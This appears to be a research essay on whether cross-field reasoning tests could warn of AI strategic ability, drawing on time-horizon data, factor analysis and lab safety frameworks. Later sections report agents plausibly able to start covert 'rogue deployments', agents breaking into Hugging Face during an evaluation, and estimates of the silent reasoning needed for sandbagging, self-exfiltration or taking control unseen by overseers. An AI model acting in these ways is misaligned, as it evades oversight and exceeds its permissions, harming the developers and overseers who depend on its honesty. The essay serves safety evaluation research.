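Strategic work rarely comes with full instructions and an automatic check. METR's earlier research found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements with a new suite that includes longer tasks and open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

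Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. There are only a few of these tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how fast models are improving.

Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of the index.

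Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the longest real tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability. Faisal reports these estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly 9 and 6 hours.

A cross-field score might be useful here because messy work requires a model to notice things that nobody mentioned, but this is only a hypothesis. Even if a model can join distant fields, it may fail a real task because it doesn't know a company's habits or can't judge what its colleagues would find useful. Including the company's background documents in the test would help separate the causes of failure.

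### What would a cross-field score add to a general one?

A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the scores. If a single general factor *g* affects every test, a model's score on test *i* is

scoreᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*g* + *s*ᵢ + random error

Here *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the test is connected to general ability, and *s*ᵢ is whatever else the test measures. When all quantities are in standard units, *λ*ᵢ² is the share of the variation in scores that general ability explains.

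The share of variation in scores that the general factor explains depends on the tests and the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across ten popular benchmarks and 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with signs of up to two further factors, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports 65.6% for 12 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only five benchmarks and 19 models.

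Other sets of tests give a weaker general factor. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models cognitive tasks with human results for comparison, and the leading component explained only 39% of the variation. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) covered 29 models and found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but they overlapped. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between that study's comprehension and reasoning factors.

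Suppose that general ability explains 75% of the variation in cross-field scores. The correlation between the two is then √0.75, or about 0.87. If *a* is the correlation between the cross-field score and strategic ability, *b* is the correlation between the general score and strategic ability, and *c* is the correlation between the two scores, the cross-field score explains this much more of the variation in strategic ability than the general score does alone:

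extra share explained = (*a* − *bc*)² ÷ (1 − *c*²)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.8, the general score alone explains 64% of the variation in strategic ability, and adding the cross-field score raises this to about 69%. If *a* is only 0.69, the cross-field score adds practically nothing. It still predicts strategic ability fairly well, but only because stronger models do better at everything.

The calculation may be too pessimistic for the most capable models, which matter most. In *CogBattery*, the leading component had a correlation of about 0.8 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, so much of it reflects the difference between small and large models. Comparing only the most capable models removes most of that difference, so strengths in particular areas count for more. Lee gives an example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 166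 on Epoch's index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in maths, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model, which divides the variation in each question's results into a general part and a part specific to its benchmark. Researchers could use it to find out what a cross-field test measures beyond general ability. The method assumes that the general and specific parts are unrelated, which is unlikely for real capabilities, according to the paper.

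Even a large specific part would not be enough to show that cross-field scores give early warning of strategic ability. Factor analysis usually compares models at one time, so it can't show which ability comes first. Researchers would have to check whether one generation's cross-field scores predicted the next generation's strategic ability, after controlling for general scores.

### Testing strategic behaviour directly

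Researchers can also test for strategic behaviour itself. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and situational awareness is the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings in pursuit of a goal. None of the leading models of the time reached a level that the researchers found concerning.

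Phuong and colleagues designed the suite to help show what a model cannot do. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to a failed cross-field test, but much less directly, because permits and wood have less to do with scheming than stealth and situational awareness do.

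Newer evidence is less reassuring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. METR considered evidence about how well the companies monitor their agents as well as the models' capabilities, so its conclusion is a judgement about the whole situation rather than a test score. Agents already carry out long chains of action outside intended tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

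Models already have some strategic ability, so cross-field tests are unlikely to give early warning of it. They could still help with more demanding strategy, such as plans that last for months and depend on how several institutions will react. A test about violins and permits also contains nothing dangerous, and outside researchers can check it freely. Business simulations, in which models bargain with suppliers who may cheat them, have similar advantages for testing the part of strategy that involves other agents.

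### What the laboratories' safety frameworks measure

The main AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also covers machine learning research and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

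Google DeepMind's approach to strategic ability has become firmer. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, it described an exploratory method for detecting when a model's instrumental reasoning might let it undermine human control. Instrumental reasoning means choosing actions as steps towards a further goal. The levels of instrumental reasoning were only illustrative, and the company did not use them to decide which risks were acceptable.

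*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (April 2026) added a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. Tracked levels are for significant harm and sit below the critical levels, which are for severe harm. Reaching either triggers a risk assessment and a response. In its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines whether the model recognised that it was in a test or deliberately underperformed.

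The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It lists long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance as areas for further research. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and development.

None of these frameworks has a category for cross-field planning. The closest categories are long-range autonomy and the level for stealth and situational awareness, but a model could do well on either using only knowledge of computing. This gap is understandable, because the companies organise their frameworks mostly by type of harm, and joining distant knowledge is useful for almost anything. A cross-field score would work better as a trigger for extra testing than as a separate danger level.

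### Willingness, help and sudden jumps

A model may have strategic ability and never use it against anyone. Most people who want a strategic assistant want it for harmless work, such as planning a concert tour or negotiating a lease. A high score doesn't measure what a model is inclined to do, and METR treated motive as a separate question from ability. This limits what a high score can warn of, but the warning is still useful because a company that knows a model has the ability can decide to look more closely at its inclinations.

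Outside help is a more serious problem for the argument because it undermines the claim that a model must be able to join knowledge by itself. With a search engine, a model that has never connected rosewood with permits may find the connection in an orchestra's touring checklist. A team of agents can divide the work, as Behavior Forest did with travel plans, so that one checks the law, another checks the physics and a third puts the dates together. A low solo score would therefore not rule out a strategic system built from the model. The test would have to include the tools and teams that people use, and report the model's solo score separately.

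Progress can also be faster than past trends predict. Ward and colleagues extrapolated from data up to April 2026 and expected a time horizon for unwritten reasoning of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Astra reached roughly 25 minutes in 2026, about four years early. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the UK's AI Security Institute also estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes, based on maths alone.

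The jump may be smaller than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Those were software tasks with written reasoning, so the pattern may not hold for Astra's answers without written reasoning. If it does, a modest improvement in ability could raise the horizon sharply, and a warning system based on minutes would give false alarms in some ranges and late warnings in others.

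### How many hops, or how many minutes?

Two informal attempts to connect silent reasoning with harmful behaviour use different units. Rohan Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) needs about zero to three hops. Sandbagging that people could not detect even with many techniques would need a moderate to high number, and copying itself out of a company's computers or taking control from people would need a model to make a lot of hops. Subramani acknowledges not knowing how to do these things and having no specific figures for the harder ones.

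Ward and colleagues think that three minutes' worth of silent reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little for complex long-term plans to gain power. They expect that 25 minutes would allow much more subversion.

Their reassurance applied to GPT-5.5, and Astra has probably reached or come close to the 25-minute mark. On Subramani's scale, Astra's limit of about four or five hops would be enough for simple sandbagging but may fall well short of what the larger schemes require. Hops seem a better unit than minutes here because the steps of a long plan depend on one another, and Astra's results on the Einstein question showed that we can learn little about such chains from a time horizon.

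But a count of hops may understate how far ahead a model can plan. The quiz questions join obscure facts in an arbitrary order, while a practical plan might use more familiar links, which a model could follow further. Nobody has checked either scale against actual plans. Researchers could start with harmless ones by asking a model for the violinist's first move, without letting it write out its reasoning, in versions where that move depends on two, four or six later events, including a likely reply from the permit office.

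These limits apply only to reasoning that the model does not write out. A model that writes out its steps can plan much further, and the people overseeing it can read those steps, although the text may not reflect everything that shaped the plan. A cross-field test meant as a warning would therefore need to be run both with and without written reasoning. The first score would estimate how good a plan the model can make, and the second would estimate how much of that plan it could make unseen.
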